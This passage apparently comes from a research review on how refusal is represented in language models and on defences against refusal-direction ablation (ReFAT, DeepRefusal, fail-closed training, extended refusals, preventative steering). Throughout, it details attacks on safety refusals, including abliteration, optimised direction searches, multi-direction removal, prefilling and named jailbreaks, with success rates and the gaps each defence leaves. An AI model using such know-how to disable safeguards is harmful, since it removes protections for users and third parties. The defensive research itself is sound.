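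It is less clear that the models learned to absorb perturbations, because LAPT also trains them on safe responses, which could strengthen refusal on its own. On HEx-PHI, a separate set of harmful requests, unsafe answers from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 63% to 16%, which suggests a broad change in its behaviour. A model trained on the same responses without perturbations would separate the two effects, but Gu and colleagues compared the LAPT models only with the originals.

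The main experiments also used a single random seed, so it is uncertain how much the test vectors differed from the training vectors. The held-out cases contain only random perturbations, although the gradient-based vectors had worked much better than random ones on the original instruction-tuned models. At most, these results support the claim that the trained model is less sensitive to random vectors. They do not show whether a steering vector derived from the trained model would still work.

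### Correction by design and a dissected GPT-2

LAT normally changes the whole network, which makes its mechanism hard to identify. He and colleagues built a version for text classifiers in which downstream correction has to do most of the work. They froze the original model and trained only a small module at or after the attacked layer:

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are a few perpendicular unit vectors. The module removes the activation's components along them, Rh, and replaces them with Wh + b, computed from the whole activation, so it can undo a perturbation only along those directions. Because the layers before the attack are frozen, the model can't produce larger activations or move a feature to another direction before the perturbation is added.

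The module had 0.0118% as many trainable parameters as the full model, and He and colleagues report a moderate loss of robustness compared with full LAT. A low-rank correction can thus provide much of the protection, at least against the adversarial text they tested. A module that corrected only the last token worked poorly because attention carried perturbations over from earlier tokens. Correcting a span of tokens at the end of the prompt worked better, provided the module was not too close to the model's output. These results show that correction can work, but models trained with ordinary LAT may rely on a different mechanism.

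The study closest to a full dissection perturbed the embeddings instead of the residual stream. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training two copies of GPT-2 Small on the same billion tokens. One copy had ordinary training, while the other also learned to predict text under worst-case perturbations of up to 10% of the average embedding norm, a bound that again grew with the embeddings. An attack raised the ordinary copy's loss by 1.64 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), but the robust copy's by only 0.36.

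Elimadi then examined how both copies identify the recipient in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Both were right more than 99% of the time. A sparse autoencoder found 1,196 features active at the relevant tokens in the robust copy, 26% fewer than in the ordinary one. Elimadi next counted the connections between heads and MLPs that had to stay intact to preserve a given share of the model's preference for the right name.

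| Share of the preference preserved | Ordinary copy | Robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust copy needed an eighth as many connections as the other copy for a nearly complete recovery. The pattern held in the other robust models that passed Elimadi's checks and in a pair trained on different text. If adversarial training had worked by adding many backup routes, one might expect the robust models to need more connections. But a count of sufficient connections can miss backups that become active only after damage. Elimadi's test for such backups covered small sets of 10 to 14 components, in which neither copy came close to its full performance, so it could have missed some redundancy.

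Like the findings of Abbas and colleagues, these findings show that training under worst-case perturbations left the behaviour dependent on fewer components, but the two sets of findings disagree on where the perturbations have to be applied. Perturbing the embeddings simplified the representation in GPT-2, but in Llama 2 it slightly lowered the first component's share of the refusal differences, and only perturbing the residual stream raised that share. The two studies used different models, behaviours and measures, and no published study appears to apply Elimadi's methods to refusal in a LAT model.

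## Redundant refusal directions from training with earlier ones removed

A model can resist the length-limited perturbations of latent adversarial training by strengthening a single refusal direction. Strengthening that direction does not help against directional ablation, so the model then needs another way to produce the refusal. Training with directions removed is therefore the clearest test of whether a model can learn redundant refusal directions.

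### Training with one direction removed

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) starts from the finding that jailbreak prompts work much like ablating the refusal direction. In three chat models, four kinds of jailbreak moved the activations of harmful prompts against that direction. When the researchers reset the component along it to its usual value for harmful prompts, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working.

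Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests while removing refusal directions from its activations about half of the time. Each layer has its own direction, and ReFAT removes it in roughly the last three-quarters of the layers. Because the weights change during training, ReFAT recomputes the directions every four steps as the difference in mean activations between 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. The model also trains on helpful answers to harmless requests, with no directions removed. ReFAT doesn't need a gradient search for a perturbation, so it uses about a tenth of the compute that LAT does.

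Yu and colleagues argue that the refusal direction approximates the worst-case perturbation, because directions from the last few layers ranked near the top against 99 random vectors. Random vectors are a weak baseline, so this shows only that the direction does unusual damage. The training results are more informative, and the table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered under ablation.

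| Model | Original | Refusal training alone | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The middle column gives results for models trained on the same requests and refusals without ablation. It indicates that most of the gain in Llama 3 and Mistral came from the ablation.

Other groups have had trouble getting the same result. Coalson and Hong, in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with ReFAT and attacked it with a direction re-derived from the trained model. The model scored 0.734 on a harm scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.801 without ReFAT training. They ran ReFAT, a competitor to their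 own defence, at default settings that may not have suited this model, but the small gain still casts doubt on how far ReFAT generalises.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2026) describes ART, a method that makes the removal more adversarial. ART computes a direction at every layer, ablates the one whose removal makes a harmful reply most likely, and trains the model to make that reply less likely. This reduced ablation's success rate on Gemma 3 1B from 93% to 49%. On Qwen2.5-7B, Brugere and colleagues measured a harm score of 0.160 for ART under ordinary ablation but 0.598 under Heretic, a tool that searches for the most effective ablation settings.

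### Fixed, layer-wise and recomputed directions

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, use one fixed direction instead, which they compute from the original model with the selection procedure of Arditi and colleagues. Their method, DeepRefusal, ablates it at random layers and tokens:

hₜ′ = hₜ − Q · Mₜ · r̂ r̂ᵀ hₜ

Here hₜ is the activation of token t at one layer. Q is drawn once per layer and Mₜ once per token at that layer, and each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.5, the preferred setting, a token's activation at any one layer loses its component along r̂ a quarter of the time. DeepRefusal also ablates attention and MLP outputs this way. Some of its training examples begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply, after which the model has to refuse.

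Xie and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the direction in Llama-3-8B. The table gives the success rates of three attacks, and its first row is for a model trained on the same data without ablation.

| Direction removed in training | Ablating the original model's direction | Ablating a re-derived direction | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 77.7% | 3.0% |
| One fixed direction | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
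| A separate direction for each layer | 74.5% | 77.4% | 0.4% |
| Recomputed during training | 69.3% | 75.8% | 76.2% |

Layer-wise and recomputed directions gave almost no protection against ablation. Removing a direction teaches the model to refuse by other means only if the removal disables refusal. The fixed direction had passed a test for this before training. Xie and colleagues report that the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed this test, and many of the layer-wise directions may have been ineffective too. The recomputed version also did badly against prefilling, which the other two versions resisted, so that run may have had a further problem. ReFAT also recomputes its directions, so this result is another reason to doubt its reported success.

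At low values of p, a fixed direction protected only against its own removal. The next table shows how p changed the results in Llama-3-8B. The last column is the share of harmless but risky-sounding prompts that the model refused.

| p | Original model's direction | Re-derived direction | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
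| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At p = 0.3, the old direction had lost most of its effect, while a re-derived one worked about as well as before, as expected if refusal had moved to a new direction. From p = 0.5 upward, the re-derived direction failed too. Refusal may then have become redundant, or it may have moved somewhere that difference in means does not find. The model also refused more harmless prompts as p rose, but this can't fully explain why ablation failed. After ordinary refusal training, the model refused 39.5% of harmless prompts, and ablation still worked 83.5% of the time.

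The result also depends on the model. In Llama-2-7B, DeepRefusal reduced the success of the original direction to 0.0%, but a re-derived direction still worked on 36.9% of requests. In Gemma-7B, the two figures were 1.3% and 0.0%.

### Removing every direction found so far

Training with one direction removed pushes the model to develop a second refusal direction, but not a third. Coalson and Hong therefore repeat the process, each time removing all the earlier directions. They call the goal fail-closed alignment, by analogy with safety systems that deny access when a part breaks.

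Each round starts with a search for a refusal direction in the current model, using refusal direction optimisation (RDO). RDO begins with a difference-in-means estimate and adjusts it by gradient descent so that adding the direction causes refusal and ablating it prevents refusal. Coalson and Hong discard candidates that lie within the span of the earlier directions, meaning the set of all their weighted sums. However, a unit vector passes this filter if the part of it outside the span is longer than 0.00001, so a new direction can be almost the same as a combination of earlier ones.

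The second step removes the whole span of the k directions found so far, an operation called multi-feature ablation:

MFAₖ(h) = h − Qₖ Qₖᵀ h

The columns of Qₖ are k perpendicular unit vectors with the same span as r₁, …, rₖ. They must be perpendicular because removing overlapping directions one after another doesn't remove their whole span. Take h = (3, 4, 5), r₁ = (1, 0, 0) and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Removing r₁ gives (0, 4, 5), and then removing r₂ gives (−1.92, 1.44, 5), which again has a component along r₁. Removing the span of r₁ and r₂ gives (0, 0, 5).

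In the third step, the model learns to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts with this ablation active at every layer and token. To keep it from refusing everything, the training also compares it with the original model on 4,700 harmless prompts, without ablation. The loss for one prompt of each kind is

−Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, earlier tokens; MFAₖ) + λ Σₜ KL(P₀ ‖ P)

The first sum runs over the tokens yₜ of a refusal to the harmful prompt x. The second adds up the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of the original model, P₀, and the trained one, P, at each token of a reply to the harmless prompt. Coalson and Hong set λ to 1. When they trained Gemma 2 2B without the second term, the model complied with only 40.8% of harmless prompts.

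The procedure repeats from the first step, for ten rounds in all. Coalson and Hong keep the checkpoint that best resists jailbreaks on a separate set of prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the average success rate of four jailbreaks fell from 54.8% to 1.2% by the seventh round, and further rounds did not clearly improve it.

For most models, the training used refusals and helpful answers that the model itself had generated. Replies from other sources made the training less effective in Gemma 2 2B, perhaps because the model partly learned their style. The wording of refusals may also affect how many directions carry them, as Labunets (2026) argues in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*.

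### Why several directions can still fail together

To test whether removing the whole span matters, Coalson and Hong trained a second Llama-3-8B with single-feature ablation, which removed only the newest direction in each round. They then took the ten directions found during each model's training, removed them cumulatively on 200 harmful prompts, and added each one separately on 200 harmless prompts.

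| Measurement | Multi-feature ablation | Single-feature ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, nothing removed | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful compliance, all ten removed | 1% | 97% |
| Directions that reduce harmless compliance below 80% when added | 5 | 5 |
| Directions that reduce it below 10% when added | 3 | 1 |

Both models have several directions that can cause refusal, but only the first model still refuses after all ten are removed. The second model's compliance with harmful requests rose steadily as more directions were removed.

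Testing whether adding a direction causes refusal can't distinguish redundant directions from ones that depend on one another. Suppose each of ten directions adds 1 to a refusal score on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, and the model refuses when the score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 9.5, removing any one direction ends refusal, while if it is 0.5, any one direction is enough to cause it. In both cases, adding 10 units along a single direction makes the model refuse a harmless prompt. The directions are redundant only if those left after a removal still produce refusal at their normal strength.

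Single-feature ablation removes only the newest refusal direction during training, so the model can return to an older one instead of learning a new one. Coalson and Hong suggest that this keeps refusal concentrated in fewer features. In Gemma 2 2B, average jailbreak success was about five times as high with single-feature ablation as with all the earlier directions removed.

### What carries refusal when all ten are gone

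The 1% result implies that something outside the span of the ten directions carries refusal, because if refusal depended only on those directions, removing all of them would end it even with a threshold of 0.5. This is expected, since the last round of training taught the model to refuse with all ten directions removed. The test prompts were new, but the perturbation was the same one used in training, so the result supports only the narrowest of the three claims about insensitivity.

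The model is redundant only if the older directions also still work. Training does not reward this directly, because it computes the loss on harmful prompts only with those directions removed. Many of them still worked anyway. Besides the five in Llama-3-8B, six directions in Gemma 2 2B and four in Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance with harmless prompts to below 80% when added to the finished model.

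The first five directions were also active without intervention. In Llama-3-8B, their average cosine similarity with the activations was 0.07 to 0.08 on harmful prompts and at most 0.03 on harmless ones. The GCG jailbreak weakened all five signals by 10 to 15%, while two other jailbreaks, AutoDAN and PAIR, weakened the first two by 53 to 58% and the other three by 25 to 45%.

Directions 6 to 10 had cosines close to zero on every kind of prompt, so the test with ten directions was in practice closer to a test with five. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have taught the model to refuse through nonlinear operations that a search for directions misses.

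These measurements don't show whether the ten older directions can sustain refusal by themselves. The reverse test would disable whatever carries refusal outside their span and leave the ten directions intact. If the model still refused, either mechanism would be sufficient for refusal. If it complied, refusal would mostly have moved outside the span, and the old directions would be remnants that still have an effect when added to the activations. Since the mechanism outside the span is unknown, the closest available test is to find the finished model's strongest refusal direction and remove it.

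### Directions re-derived from the finished model

Coalson and Hong ran this test on four models. They computed one direction by difference in means and another by RDO, and ablated each separately. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of harmful requests the model answered with the difference-in-means direction removed, and the second is the percentage with the RDO direction removed.

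| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 / 63.5 | 92.0 / 93.0 | 91.0 / 93.0 | 60.0 / 44.0 |
| Refusal after harmful openings | 1.0 / 6.5 | 2.0 / 16.0 | 1.5 / 4.5 | 42.5 / 22.5 |
| Embedding perturbations | 0.0 / 3.5 | 0.0 / 13.5 | 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 25.0 |
| LAT | 7.0 / 3.0 | 51.5 / 23.5 | 56.5 / 37.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 |
| DeepRefusal | 1.0 / 2.5 | 16.0 / 37.5 | 0.0 / 22.0 | 9.0 / 6.5 |
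| Fail-closed | 1.5 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 17.0 | 0.0 / 1.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Fail-closed training has the lowest average, 2.5%, and this is better evidence of redundancy than the test with the training directions. The strongest single direction that either method found left most refusals in place in all four models. But Llama-3-8B, the model in the main experiment, has the weakest result. It appears immune when tested with difference in means, but the optimised direction made it answer 17% of the requests.

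In that model, fail-closed training was also no better than two methods that never ablate a direction. Training on refusals after harmful openings gave 2.0 and 16.0%, and embedding perturbations gave 0.0 and 13.5%. The models trained with these two methods refused far more in general, complying with only 26% and 18% of 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 92% for the fail-closed model. A strong tendency to refuse could make ablation less effective even without redundant refusal directions. This is a weaker explanation for the fail-closed model, which resisted ablation about as well while remaining useful.

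The gap between the two numbers in a cell is also informative, because a low first number can mean that the averages gave a poor estimate of the refusal direction, as they did for the embedding-trained Llama 2 that Abbas and colleagues studied. Brugere and colleagues cause this failure deliberately with INSEP, which trains harmful and harmless activations to overlap along the difference-in-means direction while the model keeps refusing, so an attacker who compares averages learns little. INSEP reduced the harm score of Qwen2.5-7B under ablation from 0.801 to 0.052, but they did not test it against a direction optimised on the trained model. In DeepRefusal's results for Llama-3-8B, using an optimised direction raised the figure from 16.0% to 37.5%.

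The LAT row qualifies the finding of Abbas and colleagues, whose LAT version of Llama 2 refused only 17% of requests when they removed its own refusal direction. Coalson and Hong's LAT version of the same model answered just 7%. Their model was trained with the targeted LAT of Sheshadri and colleagues, whereas Abbas and colleagues used the earlier, untargeted kind. The studies also measured different outcomes, refusals in the first and harmful answers in the second, and a reply can be neither. For LAT versions of Llama-3-8B, published success rates of this attack range from 45.0% (Yu and colleagues) to 91.0% (Xie and colleagues). Comparisons within one study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

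All the tests of fail-closed training that used re-derived directions removed one direction at a time. An attacker could instead repeat the search on the finished model and remove several new directions together, as some recent attacks do. Brugere and colleagues tested such an attack on other defences, but did not test DeepRefusal or fail-closed training.

Researchers disagree about whether separate refusal directions are separate mechanisms. One group found several refusal directions with independent effects and interpreted them as distinct mechanisms. Another found that steering along geometrically different directions gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, as if they all fed into one decision. If the second view is right, a model could have redundant inputs to refusal and still have a single point of failure downstream.

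### Neurons, prefilled replies and jailbreaks

Coalson and Hong also looked for redundancy among individual neurons. They ranked neurons by the size of their weights and inputs, selected those important on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, and set them to zero. By varying the cut-offs, they measured how much general ability the model must lose for an attacker to disable refusal.

Three of the four original models reached at least 85% harmful compliance while losing less than 8% in accuracy on general tests. After fail-closed training, passing 85% meant losing about 19% in accuracy. The original Llama-3-8B reached 88% compliance with a 13% loss, while the trained version reached only 78% with a loss of nearly 25%.

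Coalson and Hong interpret this as greater redundancy at the level of neurons. It could also mean that refusal now uses neurons that other abilities need, so removing it would harm those abilities more, even if refusal needed every one of those neurons. The study measured compliance in this test by how replies began, so some replies from badly damaged models may have counted as compliant without being useful to an attacker.

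Redundant refusal directions did not protect Llama-3-8B against prefilling. When Coalson and Hong supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant reply, the fail-closed version of the model continued with harmful content 83.5 to 87.5% of the time, although it had refused almost everything with ten directions removed. When Xie and colleagues left the harmful openings out of DeepRefusal's training, prefilling succeeded against Llama-3-8B 83.7% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the full method. In this model, everything that carries refusal probably acts mainly at the start of a reply, so an attacker who writes the start can bypass it all at once. The fail-closed versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5-14B continued with harmful content at most 5.5% of the time.

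Dependence on one refusal direction can also make a model more vulnerable to attacks through the prompt. FlipAttack, which disguises a request by reversing its word order, succeeded 82% of the time on a Gemma 2 9B trained to refuse after harmful openings. The attack reduced the activation along that model's refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction cut the success rate to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. Fail-closed training reduced FlipAttack's success on this model to 21.5%, but LAT and DeepRefusal reduced it to 0%.

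Across six jailbreaks and five models, the average success rate was 1.64% after fail-closed training, 2.08% after LAT and 3.25% after DeepRefusal. Fail-closed training's advantage over DeepRefusal was statistically significant, but its advantage over LAT was not (p = 0.051 after correction for multiple comparisons). In the ablation tests on four of these models, the average success rate was 2.5% after fail-closed training and 22.4% after LAT. Models that resist jailbreaks about equally well can therefore differ greatly in how much their refusals depend on one direction.

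## Varied refusal texts and the spread of refusal over more directions

Fine-tuning without activation perturbations can also make refusal depend less on a single direction. The wording of the refusals in the training data, especially their first words, affects how much this dependence falls.

Chat models tend to begin their refusals in the same way. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that "I" opens the large majority of refusals by Llama-3.1-8B but almost none of its other answers. In Qwen3-8B, the same is true of "I" and "As" together. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) lists the typical first tokens of refusals for three models in eight languages, and no model has more than two in any language. Labunets argues that this repetition helps explain why a single direction controls so much of refusal.

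### Why identical openings produce one direction

Fine-tuning on refusals makes the first token of each refusal, r, more likely. The loss for this token is −log p(r), where p(r) is the probability that the model gives it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the final-layer activation h is

Wp − w_r

Here w_r is the output embedding of token r, and Wp is the average output embedding, weighted by each token's predicted probability. Training therefore tends to move h towards w_r and away from Wp. If every refusal begins with "I", the same w_r appears in the gradient for every prompt. The gradients then share a direction, unless Wp cancels w_r or differs a lot between prompts.

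Gradients that share a direction have a low stable rank. For a matrix M with one vector per row, the stable rank is

sr(M) = ‖M‖_F² / ‖M‖₂² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of M and σ₂ the next largest. The stable rank is 1 if all the vectors lie along one line, and k if k perpendicular directions share the total squared length equally.

Labunets proves a lemma about the first tokens themselves. Let E be a matrix with a row for each of N refusals and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row contains a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and zeros elsewhere. EᵀE is then a diagonal matrix of token counts, so the squared singular values of E are these counts. They add up to N, which gives

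sr(E) = N / (largest count) = 1 / (frequency of the most common first token)

The stable rank is 1 when all refusals start the same way and 4 when four openings are equally common. Adding rare openings has little effect. If there are sixteen openings but half of the refusals use the same one, the stable rank is only 2.

The lemma describes the training targets, and the network could distort their pattern on the way back to earlier layers. Labunets also proves that multiplying by an invertible matrix changes the stable rank by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio of the matrix's largest to its smallest singular value. This bound is loose, since a κ of 3 allows a ninefold change. It also assumes all prompts share one Jacobian, which is not true of transformers.

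Labunets therefore measured the gradients in the 16-layer OLMo-2 1B Instruct, using 80 harmful prompts that the model refused with "I". These prompts were paired with new refusals from pools of 1 to 16 openings. Pools with more openings gave gradients of higher stable rank at layers 7 to 15. The stable rank at layer 7 was on average 2.3 times that at layer 15, so the effect of varied openings did not disappear as the gradients propagated back through the layers.

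To connect gradients with the refusal direction, Labunets took single small training steps and recorded how the activations moved. Steps on refusals moved them along the refusal direction on average, and steps on other texts moved them the opposite way. With 60 prompts per dataset, the movements had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, close to that of the differences between harmful activations and the harmless mean. The main axis of movement at layer 7 matched the refusal direction only partly, with an average cosine of 0.56. The theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning, but OLMo's later training used preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

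*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar link for a different kind of refusal, in which Qwen3-1.7B declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge. The ten tokens that the direction for this kind of refusal promotes most are all versions of "as", and nearly all of these refusals begin "As of my knowledge cutoff".

### Fine-tuning on one to sixteen openings

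In a controlled experiment, Labunets fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B Instruct to refuse 40 harmless chemistry prompts. Five versions of the training data used the same prompts, but their refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, distributed as evenly as possible. By the lemma, the first tokens had stable ranks of 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3. The last two are below 12 and 16 because 40 is not divisible by either number.

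The models learned to refuse at different speeds, so Labunets compared them at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the prompts, then re-derived each model's refusal direction there at layer 8 by difference in means and ablated it. Models trained on more openings had a higher stable rank in their activations, most clearly in the middle and late layers, and the ablation removed fewer of their refusals.

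Labunets also followed two of the models through training. Ablation reduced the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and by at most 37.5 with 16. On 40 prompts, these reductions amount to 22 and 15 refusals, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In both models the reduction was largest early in training and then shrank, so something besides varied openings also weakens ablation here.

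The direction came from the same prompts that the attack was tested on. This favours the attacker, so the weaker effect can't be due to the direction failing to transfer to new prompts.

### Refusals that explain first

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed the whole refusal. (Abliteration is a common name for directional ablation of refusal applied to the weights.) For each of 4,289 harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote a reply with a neutral overview of the topic, followed by an explicit refusal and a short ethical justification. The researchers fine-tuned three chat models on these replies and on 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Such replies are unusual, since *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that current models put an explanation before the refusal in only about 3% of cases.

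Abu Shairah and colleagues then recomputed candidate directions from each model at every layer and several token positions. They ablated the direction whose removal reduced refusal most while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. The table gives refusal rates on 550 harmful questions. Its last three columns show the effect of ablation on the models trained with extended refusals.

| Model | Original: refusal before → after | Extended: refusal before → after | Coherent replies | MMLU | Perplexity |
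|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% → 20.7% | 100.0% → 92.7% | 100% → 89.1% | 46.4 → 41.8 | 16.7 → 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100.0% → 90.9% | 100% → 98.7% | 65.0 → 64.5 | 23.7 → 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100.0% → 96.7% | 100% → 96.2% | 59.6 → 54.4 | 26.7 → 49.5 |

Ablation lowered refusal rates by 78 to 80 percentage points in the original models and by at most 9 in the extended-refusal models. The extended-refusal training had small side effects, lowering MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points and raising perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 points. All replies remained coherent until the ablation, so the loss of coherence affects only an attacker who ablates the model.

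It is less clear that the extended format caused the robustness. The study did not train a comparison model on the same prompts with short refusals, and ordinary refusal training alone can make ablation less effective, as Yu and colleagues found in Gemma-7B. The refusal rate is also the share of replies that another language model classified as safe, so an ablated model that gave only the neutral overview, or wrote nonsense, could count as refusing.

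The results fit the first-token account, because an overview of email spoofing and one of shoplifting begin with different words. But they would also fit if the refusal signal had moved to a later token position. An extended refusal starts much like a helpful answer, so the model may not need to represent the decision to refuse until the overview ends. A direction estimated at the end of the prompt would then miss most of the refusal signal. An attacker could instead estimate the direction just before the refusal sentence, but Abu Shairah and colleagues did not try this.

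The paper cites the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts as evidence that refusal had spread over more directions. In Llama 2, ablation reduced this distance from 112 to 83 in the original model and from 75 to 61 in the extended-refusal model. The smaller drop does not explain the extended-refusal model's robustness, because the original model still had the larger distance after ablation but refused only 20.7% of requests.

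### Safety data in pretraining

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, looked for a similar effect from data used much earlier, in pretraining. They tested versions of SmolLM2-1.7B pretrained on different mixtures of filtered text, unsafe text rewritten as educational material, refusal dialogues and tags marking harmful content. They gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after ablation.

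Before ablation, the model pretrained on filtered and rewritten text refused more harmful prompts than the other models, but ablation removed many of those refusals. Adding either tags or refusal dialogues made refusal more robust to ablation, and the model with both lost the fewest refusals. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the signal across the model's representations, but they did not measure this spread.

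The attack may also have been weak. It centred the harmful and harmless activations on their own means, combined them and ablated the direction of greatest variance. This centring removes the difference between the means, which the usual refusal direction depends on. The same attack had no effect on an ordinary Qwen3-14B, so resistance to it is weak evidence of how a model represents refusal.

### Redundancy or a poor average

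A higher stable rank does not imply redundancy. Suppose harmful prompts are split evenly among four perpendicular refusal directions, and each prompt activates only its own direction, with strength 1. The stable rank is 4. The average of these activations has length 0.5, and ablating its direction leaves 87% of the length of each prompt's refusal signal. Single-vector ablation may therefore fail, even though each refusal depends on only one direction.

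Now suppose that every harmful prompt activates all four directions with strength 1, and that any one of them is enough for refusal. The signal is redundant, but its stable rank is 1 because the activations are identical. Ablating their average removes all four components at once. Stable rank therefore measures how much the signal varies across prompts, and the rise that Labunets found suggests that one averaged vector captures the signal badly.

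Another of Labunets's experiments supports this reading. It varied only the prompts given to OLMo-2 1B Instruct, using sets of 80 whose refusals in the source dataset had between 1 and 16 different first tokens. The more varied sets produced activations of higher stable rank, and ablating the average of those activations did less damage. Because the model stayed the same, training could not have added backup directions.

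Averaging over different kinds of refusal can also make ablation much more effective. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) derived directions from eleven kinds of refusal, such as refusals of hate speech and of incomplete requests. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating any one of these directions removed at most 14% of refusals on a mixed set of prompts, while ablating a direction averaged over all eleven kinds removed 81%.

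Some models still refuse after an attacker removes one well-chosen direction, but not after several are removed. According to *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), removing one direction is enough to suppress refusal in small Qwen3 models, but Qwen3 8B complies with more than half of harmful requests only after at least three are removed. Brugere and colleagues report that representation rerouting, a defence that changes how a model represents harmful content, withstands the usual single-direction ablation but fails when an attacker removes a set of directions fitted to different groups of harmful prompts. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes another defence against ablation, which adds a decoy signal on harmful prompts so that the attacker removes the decoy and leaves refusal in place.

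A joint ablation could show whether varied openings create redundancy. For each opening in Labunets's fine-tuned models, an experimenter would look for a direction whose removal makes that opening unlikely. They would then run the usual redundancy test on new prompts, removing these directions one at a time and then all together. They would need to group the results by the opening the model used before any removal, because an average over all prompts would show small individual effects and a large joint effect whether or not the directions were redundant.

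| How refusal works | Removing the direction for the prompt's own opening | Removing all the directions |
|---|---|---|
| One direction per prompt | Model complies | Model complies |
| Redundant directions | Model refuses with another opening | Model complies |
| Refusal carried elsewhere | Model still refuses | Model still refuses |

Labunets left ablating several vectors together out of scope, and Abu Shairah and colleagues removed only one vector at a time. For extended refusals, a test that ablates several vectors together would also have to include directions estimated at later positions in the reply, where the explicit refusal begins.

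## Fine-tuning with a steering vector added and the opposing shift it teaches

Developers can use preventative steering, a method from 2025, when fine-tuning data might teach a model an unwanted trait, such as malice or flattery. They add the same steering vector to the model's activations at every training step to push the model towards the trait, then remove the vector after fine-tuning. The resulting model usually shows less of the trait than one fine-tuned on the same data without the vector.

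The steering vector stays the same throughout fine-tuning, unlike the perturbations in latent adversarial training, so the weights can learn an opposing shift that cancels it. If they do, the model may remain as sensitive to the vector as before.

### The simplest account

As before, f is the part of the network before the perturbation and g the part after it. Suppose g produces the answers in the training data when it reads a state h\*. Ordinary fine-tuning then teaches f to produce h\*. With steering, g reads f(x) + αv, so fine-tuning teaches

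f(x) = h\* − αv

Once the vector is gone, g reads h\* − αv, a state shifted against the trait.

How far this is from the original model depends on what the data call for. If ordinary fine-tuning would move the activation a distance p along v, preventative steering moves it

p − α‖v‖

If p = 6 and the vector has length 5, the activation moves by +1 at α = 1, stays where it was at α = 1.2, and moves by −4 at α = 2. Adding the vector therefore reduces how far the weights move towards the trait, and if the vector is strong enough, they move away from it.

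In this account g responds to v exactly as it did before, so training has recentred the model without making it insensitive. The protection even depends on that sensitivity, because a g that ignored v would give the same answers from h\* − αv as from h\*. (KL-then-steer, a related method, instead trains a model to keep its original answers while the vector is on.)

Four predictions follow. Adding the vector back at its training strength should restore h\* and the full trait. Subtracting the vector from an ordinarily fine-tuned model should produce the same behaviour as preventative steering, because g receives h\* − αv in both cases. The result should not depend on whether the model already had the trait. If the training data do not show the trait at all, fine-tuning with the vector added should leave the model with less of the trait than it started with.

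### The gradient reverses along the trait vector

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured the pressure that training puts on activations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 malicious answers to ordinary questions. The trait vector was the difference between the model's mean activations when it answered questions under instructions to be evil and under a neutral instruction. They added this vector after the 20th of 28 layers, at every token, usually with a strength of 2. Another language model scored the trained models' answers for malice from 0 to 100.

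Training adjusted low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added alongside the frozen weights. Every layer had adapters, so the later layers could change too, and treating g as fixed, as in the simple account, is an idealisation.

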